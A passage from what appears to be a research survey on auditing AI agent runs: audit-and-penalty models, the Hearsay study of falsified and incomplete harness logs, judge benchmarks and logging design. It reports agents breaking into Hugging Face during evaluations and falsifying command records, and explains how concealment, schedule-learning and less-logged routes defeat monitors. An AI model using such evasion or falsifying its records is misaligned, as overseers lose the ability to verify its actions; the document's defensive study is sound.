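When the provider audits 10% of the time, both agents violate openly, and it catches each of them 10% of the time. Tripling the audits deters the first agent. The second now does better by concealing its violation, and the provider catches it only 6% of the time. If the two agents do equal numbers of tasks, violations fall by half but detected violations fall by 70%, so a provider that judged its progress by detections would overestimate it.

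In *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), a separate theoretical model of penalties for cheating, concealment becomes the better choice when the expected penalty for cheating that any audit would discover exceeds the cost of concealment divided by the amount by which concealment lowers the detection rate. With the numbers above, that threshold is 3/0.8 = 3.75, which a penalty of 20 reaches when audits take place about 19% of the time.

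A larger penalty would deter the second agent too. Deterrence requires *a* to be at least (*g* − *c*)/(*d* × *S*) for every way of concealing the violation. With a penalty of 20, this minimum is 175%, so even constant audits would fail. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers the minimum to 3.5%, so rare audits are enough.

This changes if the agent can erase the evidence. Suppose erasing all of it lowers the agent's payoff by 3. Then *d* is zero and the violation is worth 7, no matter how often the provider audits or how large the penalty is. The provider has to make erasure lower the payoff by more than 10 or make violation less attractive, for example by giving credit for stopping when a task has no authorized solution. With the original penalty and audits 30% of the time, a credit of 8 would be enough, since the agent gets 7 from a violation it erases and 4 from one it doesn't.

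Gans and Holden prove that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in their model under three conditions:

- Evidence of the violation survives concealment.
- The agent can't find out before it acts whether an audit will take place.
- The penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward.

The second condition matters because an agent that learns the audit schedule can violate only when no audit is due. If learning the schedule lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and a violation raises it by 10, this strategy has an expected payoff of 10 × (1 − *a*) − 2, where *a* is the audit rate. Audits would have to happen at least 80% of the time to make the strategy unprofitable, however large the penalty.

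An anchored log that the agent can't reach helps with the first condition, because rewriting the command history would leave a visible mismatch. But the model's definition of concealment also includes routing a step through a less closely logged part of the system. Sealing the log doesn't make such routing harder and could make it relatively more attractive.

All of this is theoretical, and nobody has measured how closely real AI agents resemble the agent in the model, which knows the odds and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change which action an agent prefers, and that an agent may give up nothing by concealing its actions when it uses the provider's computers.

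They apply the model to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents already had the answers they needed but continued because they expected a check on how they had obtained them, although OpenAI's grader made no such check. Some developed ways to falsify a record of their commands.

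Gans and Holden conclude that the first condition held because the evidence of the main violation survived. The other two failed because the agents expected to lose at most the credit for the task, and because OpenAI had fixed the grader in advance, which made the grader worth investigating. The explanation is plausible, but they fitted it to a single incident after the fact, so it doesn't test the model.

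When detections fall after a company introduces a penalty, the company needs to know whether violations have stopped or are being hidden. *Fixed or just hidden?* proposes a second monitor that is not used in training and is better at detecting concealed cheating. Both monitors read the same random sample of runs, and the company counts the runs that only one of them flags. If the second monitor flagged significantly more than half of these, concealment is probably spreading. In the paper's example, a sample of 500 runs reveals the change about a third sooner than a sample of 200. The test assumes that the two monitors detect each kind of behaviour independently, which is doubtful for two language models.

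## Auditing agent runs with a reader and with a second record

A sealed log can still be false or incomplete, so a monitor has to find the problem by reading the log itself or by comparing it with another record. In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues tried both approaches on logs from real coding agents. They named the study after the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct doesn't prove what it did.

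The first step was an audit of what agent software records. A language model read the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. The other three each kept an append-only log, but the framework wrote it itself. A model from another company gave the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen. People rechecked only the disputed verdict and sided with the first model. The audit left out products whose source code isn't public, such as Claude Code.

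### The runs and the readers

Five of the sixteen harnesses then worked on fourteen coding tasks. Eight tasks recreated faults from production incidents, such as a "dry run" option that should have changed nothing but still wrote data. The other six came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. Each harness ran each task twice, for at most seven minutes.

| Model that drove the agent | Harnesses | Runs |
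|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 140 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 140 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 84 |

Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro read the records. For each run, a reader received the harness's record and two files that the researchers had produced themselves, one showing the output of the failing test before the run and the other showing the final changes to the code. It had to list the agent's steps, name the fault in the code, judge whether the agent had fixed it, and decide whether someone had altered the record. It also had to quote the passages it relied on and label how well supported each one was.

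A fixed rule for each log format then located every quotation and identified its author. A quotation is *corroborated* if it comes from anything other than the agent's own words. This standard is generous because it includes tool output that the harness copied into its log. A quotation is *witnessed* only if someone outside the harness wrote it, which here means the two added files. In one record, a tool's output shows that a test file is unchanged, and the agent then writes that all checks pass. Only a quotation from the tool output counts as corroborated. Five people checked a sample of 100 quotations and agreed with the rule on 82.

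The table shows the results for the runs that Claude Sonnet 5 drove.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault from the final code alone | 17% | 14% | 3% |
| Named the fault with the record | 91% | 74% | 81% |
| Quotations the reader called corroborated | 87% | 96% | 94% |
| Quotations the rule found corroborated | 69% | 41% | 48% |
| Quotations the rule found witnessed | 22% | 16% | 16% |
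| Altered records flagged | 49% | 85% | 49% |
| Clean records flagged | 5% | 42% | 20% |

### Good answers, overrated evidence

The records clearly helped the readers find the fault, though the reported success rates are probably too high. Three models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, graded the answers by majority vote. In a sample of 25 answers based on the record, the models accepted 18, while human graders accepted only 12. When five people read one record per task, their majority answer named the fault in 11 of the 14 tasks.

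All three models overrated their evidence. The share of quotations they marked as corroborated was 18 points too high for Claude, 55 for Gemini and 46 for DeepSeek. Between 4% and 15% of their quotations did not appear in the material. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues predicted that Claude's gap would again be at least 10 points; it was 30. So when a monitor reports that tool output supports its verdict, its operator should have a program look up the quotations, as the researchers did.

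The readers did almost as well without the harness's record. In one test, the researchers replaced it with the program runs, file changes and terminal text captured by the sandbox, the closed environment around the agent. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek then named the fault in 86%, 70% and 73% of runs. A company that distrusts a harness's log could therefore give its monitor the sandbox's record instead and lose only a few percentage points of accuracy, at least on tasks like these. That record still depends partly on the harness, which printed the terminal text.

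### Altered and false records

To test whether readers notice tampering, the researchers copied 115 records and changed each copy in one place. They removed an entry, rewrote one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one) or added one for something that never happened. They refined their method until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, picked out the altered one only 57.5% of the time, down from 84% and not significantly better than chance. The results therefore apply to careful falsification, and readers would presumably catch clumsy changes more often.

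With equal numbers of altered and clean records, Claude and Gemini would both be right about 72% of the time, but they make different kinds of errors. Claude misses half the alterations and rarely flags a clean record. Gemini catches most alterations but flags two in five clean records, so its false alarms would far outnumber the real cases if tampering were rare. Twenty human annotators did worse than either model. Three of them judged each record, and their majority verdicts flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

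Missing entries were especially hard to notice. DeepSeek flagged 22% of the records with an entry removed and 20% of the clean records, so it had almost no ability to detect omissions. It flagged 80% of the records with an invented entry. Claude flagged 39% of the records with an entry removed and 66% of those with an invented entry.

In these tests, the researchers altered the records after the run. They also made one harness, aider, write false records during the run. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a claim that every test had passed, which the model never wrote. The hash chain the researchers had added to aider verified on all 28 false records because it covered whatever aider wrote.

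They then asked two of the readers directly whether each record was a faithful account of the run. The table shows how many records each reader called unfaithful.

| Record | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 of 13 | 11 of 14 |
| Reply left out | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| False statement added | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

DeepSeek distrusted nearly everything. Claude recognized every false statement because the record contained no output from the tests that had supposedly passed. But its answer depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether someone had altered the record after the run, Claude flagged only 9 of the 14. When they asked only what had happened, it quoted the false statement as the agent's report in all 14. A monitor asked to reconstruct events may therefore repeat an entry that it would have doubted if asked about the log itself.

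### A second writer at two points

The other approach uses a program to compare two records. Every harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues placed a *second writer* at both points. On the model side, a relay program carries all traffic and logs every request from the harness and every reply from the model. On the environment side, another process logs every program that starts and every file that changes. The researchers call the combined record the *ledger* and keep it outside the harness.

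A program splits the harness's record into units, such as one model reply or one tool output, and compares them with the ledger. If a unit appears only in the ledger, the harness omitted it. If a unit appears only in the record, someone invented or changed it. In the aider runs with the false statement, the ledger held the model's real reply and nothing after it, so the statement had no match. The comparison found the falsehood in all 28 false aider records.

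Checking records against the ledger takes about 230 lines of core code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format. Some formats also need exemptions for text that a harness has good reason to write without sending it to the model. The ledger needs to store about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, though the researchers' version stored 2.78 times as much because it saved a new copy whenever a harness rewrote its log. The relay added about a millisecond to each model call.

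The table shows how well the comparison worked on altered copies of the records. In the first row, the program could compare each altered copy with its original. In the other rows, it had only one copy at a time, as an auditor would. The last column counts false alarms about invented or changed text.

| Records | Alterations found | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude runs, which the researchers used to write the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
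| DeepSeek runs | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 with all exemptions, 37 of 115 with only those named beforehand |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on the other two harnesses, under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

On the DeepSeek runs, the program found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewritten entries and 38 of 43 invented ones. Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so the model side of the ledger doesn't contain it. The researchers had specified an exemption for this in one log format, but they extended it to two others after reading the DeepSeek records, so the figure of 1 in 115 is too favourable.

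The GPT-5.5 test avoids this problem because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The program raised no false alarms in 84 records, but that is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4%. When the researchers compared each of 199 clean records with the ledger of a different task, the program flagged all of them, so the rules were not too lax to flag anything.

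The zero in the table covers only invented or changed text. The search for missing text found gaps in 15 of the 84 clean GPT-5.5 records. The harness had dropped something, so the gaps were real, but an auditor looking for tampering would still have to investigate each one.

### The calls that SWE-agent dropped

All 15 records came from SWE-agent, a widely used harness that Dai and colleagues ran without modification. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply, prompts the model for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an unsupported setting. In the GPT-5.5 runs, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the log, and 19 of the 28 runs had at least one gap.

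SWE-agent doesn't carry out the calls it rejects, so its log may still contain every action the agent took, though the rejected attempts are missing. If an agent tried to delete production rows and SWE-agent rejected the reply for containing two calls, no rows would be deleted, but a monitor looking for dangerous attempts would find no sign of this one.

How often a record was misleading depended heavily on the harness. The researchers compared 365 unaltered records with a ledger and found 33 that would have misled a reader. Of these, 31 came from SWE-agent, making up 37% of its records, while less than 1% of the other harnesses' records were misleading. Nothing in a SWE-agent record shows whether it has a gap, so the researchers found the dropped calls only because they had the ledger as a second record.

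### When the model receives the false result too

Comparing the log with the model traffic can't expose false information if the harness also sends that information to the model, because the two records then agree. The researchers built this case by adding code to the harness mini-swe-agent that replaced a failed test result with a passing one before the result reached either the model or the log. In the 11 of 14 runs that had a failed result to replace, the recorded model traffic also contained the false result.

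The environment-side record exposed the false result. When a program ends, it returns a number called an *exit code*, and a test program returns zero only if the tests passed. The second writer had logged these codes from outside the harness. They contradicted the false result in all 11 runs and raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary ones. An exit code doesn't show what a program printed, so it can't reveal a falsified row count or file name.

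In 12 of the 14 runs, the agent fixed the fault despite the false test results. In the other two, Claude correctly reported that the fault remained when it had only the harness's record. When it also had the ledger, it wrongly reported both times that the agent had fixed the fault. Two runs are very few, but they show how a second record can mislead a reader if one false source feeds both.

Giving readers the ledger generally changed little. On the Claude runs, the share of faults they named changed by two points or less. On the GPT-5.5 runs, the share Claude named as a reader fell by six points. Readers quoted more witnessed material (up 12 points for Claude and 5 for each of the others), but the share of corroborated quotations barely changed. Most of what they quoted from the ledger was the agent's own words, and the ledger proves only that the agent wrote them.

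The researchers never gave the models the ledger when asking them to find alterations, so the models had one record to check while the program had two. The study shows that the second record matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that a program uses it better than a capable model would.

### How far to trust the second writer

A ledger doesn't help if the harness can bypass it or write to it. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness ran in a closed network whose only exit was the relay, and no connection bypassed it. The researchers also tested the comparison against an adversary that knew its rules. It worked except for one gap, which they then closed.

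The sandbox operator could still rewrite the ledger. To check for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from these runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 73% of the calls, and without a copy, an outsider has to trust the operator.

In the case of the missing production rows, a ledger would help answer the question that the four records leave open. If the model traffic contains a request to delete the rows, the agent asked for the deletion, whatever the harness log shows. If there is no such request, the agent probably wasn't responsible, provided that the relay was its only route to a model. The harness could still have sent a wrong command by mistake. The environment side might not show this, because it logs programs and files but not the text of a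 database query.

It is less clear how well the comparison would work elsewhere. One operator ran all the tests, and no task took more than seven minutes. Over a run of many hours, a harness may condense the agent's history, restart, or start other agents. Each of these creates legitimate differences between the two records, so the program would probably need more exemptions. Every exemption can let a false entry pass.

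The readers' results may also be out of date, because none of the three models was among the strongest available by the end of 2026. Newer models may detect more of the alterations that leave some trace in the record, such as a test result that doesn't fit the code, but no reader can detect an omission that leaves none.

### PeerReview and accountable virtual machines

Computer scientists developed this kind of checking long before AI agents existed. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks whose computers belong to different owners. Each computer signs its messages and keeps a tamper-evident log of everything it sends and receives. Any other computer can request this log and replay it through a trusted copy of the software. If the copy sends different messages from those in the log, the log proves that the computer was faulty.

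Some faults can be detected only when several parties compare what they received. In the paper's example, a server has 10 units of storage to lend. It grants 5 to one client and, at the same time, 8 to another. Each grant is valid on its own, so the clients can prove that the server overpromised only by comparing their messages.

PeerReview can't check information that enters the network from outside. If a faulty weather station reports a light breeze as a gale, its log will still be consistent. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest comparing the report with nearby stations or a satellite image. The false test results in mini-swe-agent are the same kind of problem, and the exit codes were the second source to compare them with.

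A missing message is also hard to interpret, because it may just be late. PeerReview therefore marks a silent computer as suspected, and removes the mark if the computer answers. PeerReview treats a fault as proven only when a computer has sent something that the correct software would not have sent.

Replay works only if the software always does the same thing with the same inputs. Language models usually don't, so an auditor can't replay an agent's decisions. An auditor could still replay the harness's fixed code, using the logged model replies as inputs, and check whether it produces the same record. But this would not have exposed SWE-agent's gaps, because the released software drops those calls by design and a correct copy would drop them too. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they distinguish breaking a protocol from defeating its purpose.

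*Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) moves the recording from the software to the virtual machine beneath it, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. The virtual machine records enough for an auditor to check later whether the software behaved as intended. Haeberlen and colleagues gave the example of the video game Counterstrike in a conference talk. Each player's own computer keeps count of the ammunition, and the other players can't tell from their screens whether someone has changed that count.

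The method works on unmodified programs, so the software's developer doesn't have to cooperate. Likewise, the second writer in *Hearsay* monitored SWE-agent without changes to its code. A company can therefore add a second record to a harness it bought, provided it controls the machine and the network around it.

### Judges of research agents

*Hearsay* covers only coding agents. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on research agents, which search for information and write long reports. They took existing runs and reports and had a language model insert one fault into each, such as an invented finding, a wrong source for a claim or a search that ignored part of the question. Two people confirmed that each edited version contained the fault and the original didn't. The researchers call the resulting 472 pairs REFLECT.

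Fourteen models acted as judges and scored the two versions separately. A judgment counted as correct if the original got a strictly higher score. GPT-OSS-120B did best on reasoning faults, with 45.7% correct. GPT-5.3-Codex did best on tool-use faults, with 54.5%, and on faults in the final report, with 47.5%.

A tie counts as a failure, so a figure below 50% doesn't necessarily mean a judge did worse than a coin toss. A judge that gives both versions a four out of five fails that pair, even if it noticed the fault and considered it minor. One model, Qwen3-32B, was right on none of the 140 reasoning pairs. The results show that a fault often doesn't lower a judge's score, which matters if a company uses scores to decide which runs people should review. They don't show how often the judges would have found the fault if asked to look for it.

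Judging a single step or passage worked much better than judging the whole run or report. The table shows how often two of the judges were right when they scored with a list of criteria.

| Judge | Reasoning, whole run | Reasoning, single step | Report, whole | Report, single passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |

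A monitor doesn't know in advance which step is faulty, so it would have to judge every step to get this gain. It would also need to read the whole run, because some faults are easier to notice there. For example, judges who could read everything more often recognized that an agent had summarized its findings without adjusting its search.

The two studies measure different problems. In REFLECT, the faults are poor work by the agent, and the trace often contains evidence of them, such as a source that doesn't support the claim. A better reader could find most of these faults. In *Hearsay*, the record is false, and the evidence of that may exist only outside the record.

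### What a judge has to see

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much that missing evidence helps a judge by giving the same judge the same text with and without its source material. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system answered that the passages it had found didn't settle the question. When the judge read only this answer, it found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also had the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range per square foot.

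Three judges then checked 1,100 claims. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The documents raised scores by about 0.2, while the judges differed from one another by only about 0.02, even though the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. A company that has to choose between a better monitor and access to a missing log should probably start with the log.

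Judges found nearly as many errors with a small part of the source as with all of it. In a test on answers to questions, the three source sentences closest to each claim made up 11% of the material. Given only these, a judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. It also made more false accusations, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36. When the researchers numbered the source sentences and required a citation for every complaint, false accusations fell to 2.88.

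Extra material can also make a judge less accurate. Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on news summaries, and its balanced accuracy rose from 0.565 to 0.769 when it had the original article. It fell to 0.618 when they added a correct summary written by a person, because the judge began to flag accurate sentences whose content wasn't in that summary. A reference answer did help on questions with only one right answer. An incident report, like the added summary, leaves out most of what happened, so a monitor that reads it beside a full log could wrongly treat genuine log entries as suspicious because they are missing from the report.

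A judge's feedback can also make an agent's work worse. In one experiment, AI systems revised answers that already met 84% of a list of requirements. After feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the task, the revised answers met only 70%. When the researchers told the systems to revise but gave no feedback, the answers met 87%. A monitor that corrects an agent during a run therefore needs to know the agent's instructions as well as its actions.

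The effect of the source documents is large and appeared with all three judges. The researchers also tested 81 predictions from their theory of this effect, but only 32 met the bar they had set. They had committed the predictions to a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't verify when the researchers wrote them, and a log that only its writer holds has the same weakness.

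Their results differ from those of *Hearsay*, where a second record hardly helped the readers. Those readers could already name most faults from the first record, and much of the ledger repeated it. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the source contained facts that the judge could not learn otherwise. A ledger contains such facts only where it differs from the harness's log. It may therefore work best for a program to find the differences and give the monitor those entries, the few around them and a note of who wrote each one. Neither study tested this combination.

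## What deterministic record-keeping has to capture

A program can compare two records only if their entries share something to match on. In the database example, the harness log and the audit log both list deletes, but no field links an entry in one to an entry in the other. Nobody can add that field after the run, so engineers have to decide beforehand what each entry will contain.

*Deterministic record-keeping* means that fixed code writes an entry for every event of a stated kind, so no model chooses what to record. It doesn't require a *deterministic agent*, which is an agent that always takes the same actions when it gets the same inputs. The logging code writes down whatever the agent did, even if the agent's model picks its words at random. A deterministic agent may also keep no log at all. A *replayable run* is one that somebody can reconstruct step by step from stored data, which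 must include both the agent's commands and the results it got back.

Deterministic code can still produce a misleading record. SWE-agent consistently logs the replies it accepts and drops those it rejects, so its log is complete only for accepted replies. Operators should therefore state which kind of event a log covers.

Letting a model choose what to record is riskier. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which programs that condense an agent's history kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. If the condensed history drops an instruction to work only in staging, and no other record contains it, an auditor may never find it. A model that fills in log fields also reads untrusted text, where an attacker can hide instructions.

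Some checks do need a model, such as whether a reworded summary still contains a constraint. For these, Shah and Kathrotia suggest having the harness extract the constraints from the user's messages before any outside content arrives. A model then looks for each constraint in the summary, and a fixed rule blocks or repairs the summary if one is missing. The harness stores the model's prompt and answer so that an auditor can inspect the check.

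### What each entry needs

| Field | Disagreement it can settle |
|---|---|
| Operation identifier, shared across systems | Whether two entries describe one operation, a retry or separate operations |
| Sequence number | Whether a log has lost entries |
| Arguments that set the effect | Whether two similar commands had the same target |
| Result or exit code | Whether a requested action took place |
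| Acting identity | Which person or program used an account |
| Authorization | Whether someone approved this action beforehand |
| Versions of the model, tools and policy | Which software and rules applied at the time |

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives an example of why the operation identifier has to be shared. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer's record shows an order through the user's account, the agent provider's shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's shows the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task.

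Luitel proposes attaching a random task reference to every request and including it in each company's records. The reference gives the agent no authority by itself. The provider also signs a record that links the reference to the user's account, the agent and the limits the user approved. The retailer checks that record before completing a purchase.

The harness also needs to link each result to the call that produced it. In the replay study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a monitor relied on text in the tool output to determine where information came from. One planted line made it miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to a call the harness had issued fixed this weakness.

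Sequence numbers are most useful when two systems record the same ones. Suppose a harness numbers its commands and the database server logs the numbers it receives. If the server has commands 1 to 4 and the harness log has only 1, 2 and 4, the harness log is missing command 3. A lost entry at the end leaves no gap in the numbers, so a log also needs a closing entry with the total count.

A log entry can be useless if it omits the action's arguments. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the share of relevant actions that appear in a log and the share of required fields that are preserved for each one. A log that records every delete but no table names does well on the first measure and badly on the second. The harness should also take these values from as close to the effect as it can. For example, the database name that the server returns is right even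 if a configuration error mislabels the production connection.

The result field needs an "unknown" value for cases where the connection breaks before the server confirms a delete. The delete may have succeeded, so an entry that says "failed" could needlessly contradict the server's log.

Authorization is a separate field from identity because an agent can act under its own name without permission. Zhao et al. compare this to a common payment control in which one person approves a payment, another makes it, and a separate record holds the approval. They don't think a person has to confirm every action, since frequent requests may lead people to approve without reading. One approval can cover a batch of actions if it lists them.

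Recording the policy version settles disputes about which rules applied to an action. If a new policy required approval for deletes starting at noon, an unapproved delete at 11:50 complied and one at 12:10 did not, even though the two log entries may otherwise look the same.

A log should include refused attempts too. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log includes only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent reworked it to get past the check. They also note that when a log has no approval step, either no approval took place or nobody recorded it. Entries marking the start and end of each phase might resolve this ambiguity, but Nian and colleagues treat it as an open problem.

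They then prove a simple result about missing fields. Let *F* be the set of fields needed to decide whether a run complied with a policy. If any field in *F* is missing from every step that could help decide the question, the policy is undecidable for that run, however many entries the log has. Suppose an agent may not contact outside services after it reads customer data unless it has first removed personal details. No one can tell from a log of a million calls whether the agent complied if no entry shows which data were customer data.

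### The missing field in the database example

Suppose the server's audit log contained the full text of both delete commands, the number of rows each removed, a sequence number and the policy version. This would establish whether anyone deleted production rows, but not whether the agent did, because the identity field holds only the name of a shared account.

The company could close this gap by giving the agent its own credential, the data a program presents to prove its identity. The server would then log the agent's name beside each command it runs. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends one unique identifier per agent and short-lived credentials cryptographically tied to it. The draft, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, also forbids giving the language model access to the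 credentials. A fixed password in a configuration file meets none of these requirements, since anyone who finds it can use it.

If the agent finds the shared account's password in a file, it too can delete rows under that name, and the server's log will record the shared account instead of the agent. The company therefore has to retire the account or restrict where people and programs can use it.

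Alternatively, the harness could attach an operation identifier to every command, and the server could log that identifier. A production delete with an identifier from the agent's run would be strong evidence that the harness sent it. A delete without one would count against the agent's involvement only if every command from the harness carried an identifier and the agent had no other way to reach the database.

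Identification across companies is less precise. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), so a website can check that a request came from that agent. But Luitel points out that a retailer may recognize the provider without being able to identify the particular agent, let alone the task. The agent may also have been acting on another agent's orders. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent delegates a task to a second, which uses an outside tool to fetch sensitive data. If the log contains only the second agent's call, the auditor can see which agent made the call but not which one delegated the task.

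### Putting events in order

Logs from different machines also need a common order, and clocks often can't provide it. Suppose a harness sends a delete command, the database server runs it, and an engineer on a third machine withdraws the agent's permission to delete.

| Event | Local clock | Logical clock | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: the harness sends the delete | 14:05:12 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
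| *b*: the server runs the delete | 14:05:10 | 2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| *c*: the permission machine withdraws permission | 14:05:11 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |

According to the local clocks, the server ran the delete two seconds before the harness sent it. That is impossible, so at least one clock is wrong, and a monitor can't tell from the times whether the agent still had permission.

Leslie Lamport proposed a way to order events without reliable clocks in a 1978 paper, *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*. One event *happened before* another in any of these cases:

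- Both took place in the same process, and the first came earlier.
- The first was the sending of a message and the second was its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

If none of these holds in either direction, the events are *concurrent*, meaning only that the messages don't determine their order. Here *a* happened before *b*, because the server received the command from the harness. Event *c* is concurrent with both.

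A *logical clock* is a counter that gives the earlier of two events the lower number whenever this relation orders them. Each process adds one to its counter before every event and sends the counter's value with every message. A process that receives a message sets its own counter to the larger of the two values, plus one. The harness therefore sends its command with a 1, and the server runs it at 2. But a lower number doesn't prove that an event happened first. The withdrawal of permission has a 1 and the delete a 2, yet either may have come first.

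A *vector clock* removes this ambiguity by keeping one counter per process. An event happened before another exactly when none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower. By this test, the event at (1, 0, 0) happened before the one at (1, 1, 0). But (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) each have a counter that is higher than the other's, so the delete and the withdrawal are concurrent.

If the server and the permission machine exchanged no messages, no counter can establish after the fact whether a delete came before or after the withdrawal of permission. The company has to make the machines exchange a message, for example by requiring the server to request approval from the permission machine before each delete. The permission machine's log would then show whether it replied before or after the withdrawal. An approval sent just before the withdrawal still proves only that permission was valid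 at the time of the check.

The same relation helps establish whether the agent checked which database it was connected to before it deleted anything. If the harness received the answer before calling the model for its next step, the check came first, regardless of the timestamps. But models can request several tool calls in one reply. If this agent requested the check and the delete together, the result of the check can't have influenced the decision to delete, even if it arrived before the delete ran. The harness should log which results the model had received before it requested each tool call.

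Logical clocks miss influences that travel outside the recorded system. If an engineer phones a colleague, who then deletes database rows, no recorded message links the call to the deletion. Logical clocks also don't measure how much time passed, so a useful entry also includes the time from a physical clock.

### Replaying a run

The model picks its words partly at random, so to make a run replayable, the harness has to store everything that reached it from outside, including the user's messages, the model's replies, tool results, clock readings and the order in which parallel results arrived. A replay program then runs the harness code again and supplies the stored reply or result whenever the code calls the model or a tool. The code goes through the same steps as before, but no tools run, so replaying a delete command does not delete anything.

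An auditor can use a replay to rebuild the exact prompt behind the delete and see whether it still contained the instruction to stay in staging. Testing what the agent would have done with a different prompt requires new calls to the model, because the stored reply was generated from the original prompt. If the agent deletes production rows in 30 of 50 new attempts without the instruction and in 2 of 50 with it, the missing instruction is a plausible cause. However, these attempts only measure how often the agent tends to delete the rows under each prompt, and the original run could have been an exception.

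The stored prompt may also omit something that influenced the model. To save time, the server that runs a model keeps a *KV cache* of intermediate results from text it has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of cases in which an agent had abandoned a line of work and the harness had removed it from the prompt, but the server had kept the cached results. In 25 of 63 cases, those results changed a decision they should not have affected. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. An auditor who read only the stored prompts would have found nothing wrong, so Shah and Kathrotia want each action's entry to identify the cache and server session used for it. They expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session open across many turns.

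If nobody saved a record of the run, the text itself may still hold some information. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. In teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text to the right agent without conventional logs. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers in a separate test, agent-level attribution was only 22–24%, though other methods reached about 4% at best. The method can show which agent wrote a passage, but not whether an agent complied with a policy or deleted a row.

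### Speed, storage and privacy

Recording adds little delay. *Auditable Agents* reports that Aegis, a gate that inspects each tool call before it runs, adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Over 1,000 calls, the delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of them and 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. Nian and colleagues put a typical model reply at 1 to 30 seconds, so the gate slows an agent by less than 1%. The delay includes a network round trip and a policy decision as well as logging. Aegis records the tool's name, its full arguments and output, the time and the decision, but not the whole chain of delegation.

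False alarms may be a bigger problem than the delay. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set but wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that makes 100 calls per run would trigger about one false alarm each run. A company that needs only the records can avoid this by logging calls without blocking them.

Shah and Kathrotia built a recorder into the harness and tested it on 240 runs with deliberately inserted faults. Its fixed checks took microseconds, and its records revealed violations that ordinary tool-call logs did not show. Because the recorder is part of the harness, it depends on the harness being sound.

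Storage grows faster than the number of calls because the harness sends the model the whole history each time. If each of 100 calls adds 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text), storing every prompt in full takes 10.1 million tokens, while storing only the additions takes 200,000. Shah and Kathrotia's format avoids the repetition by putting identifiers and hashes in each entry and keeping the full text elsewhere. They warn that if an agent saves something from a conversation to its permanent memory, the harness must keep that part of the conversation for as long as the memory exists, or nobody can trace where the memory came from.

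Privacy is the harder problem, since the call arguments that settle a dispute are often sensitive, such as an email's recipient or the text of a database query. Shah and Kathrotia recommend *keyed hashes* for fixed identifiers. If a log uses ordinary hashes, anyone who can read it can hash a list of known email addresses and look for matches. Keyed hashes limit this to people with the secret key, while still letting an auditor see that two entries have the same value. Text that people need to read goes into an encrypted or restricted store. If the company later deletes the text, its hash can stay in the log, though an auditor can't read the text from the hash alone.

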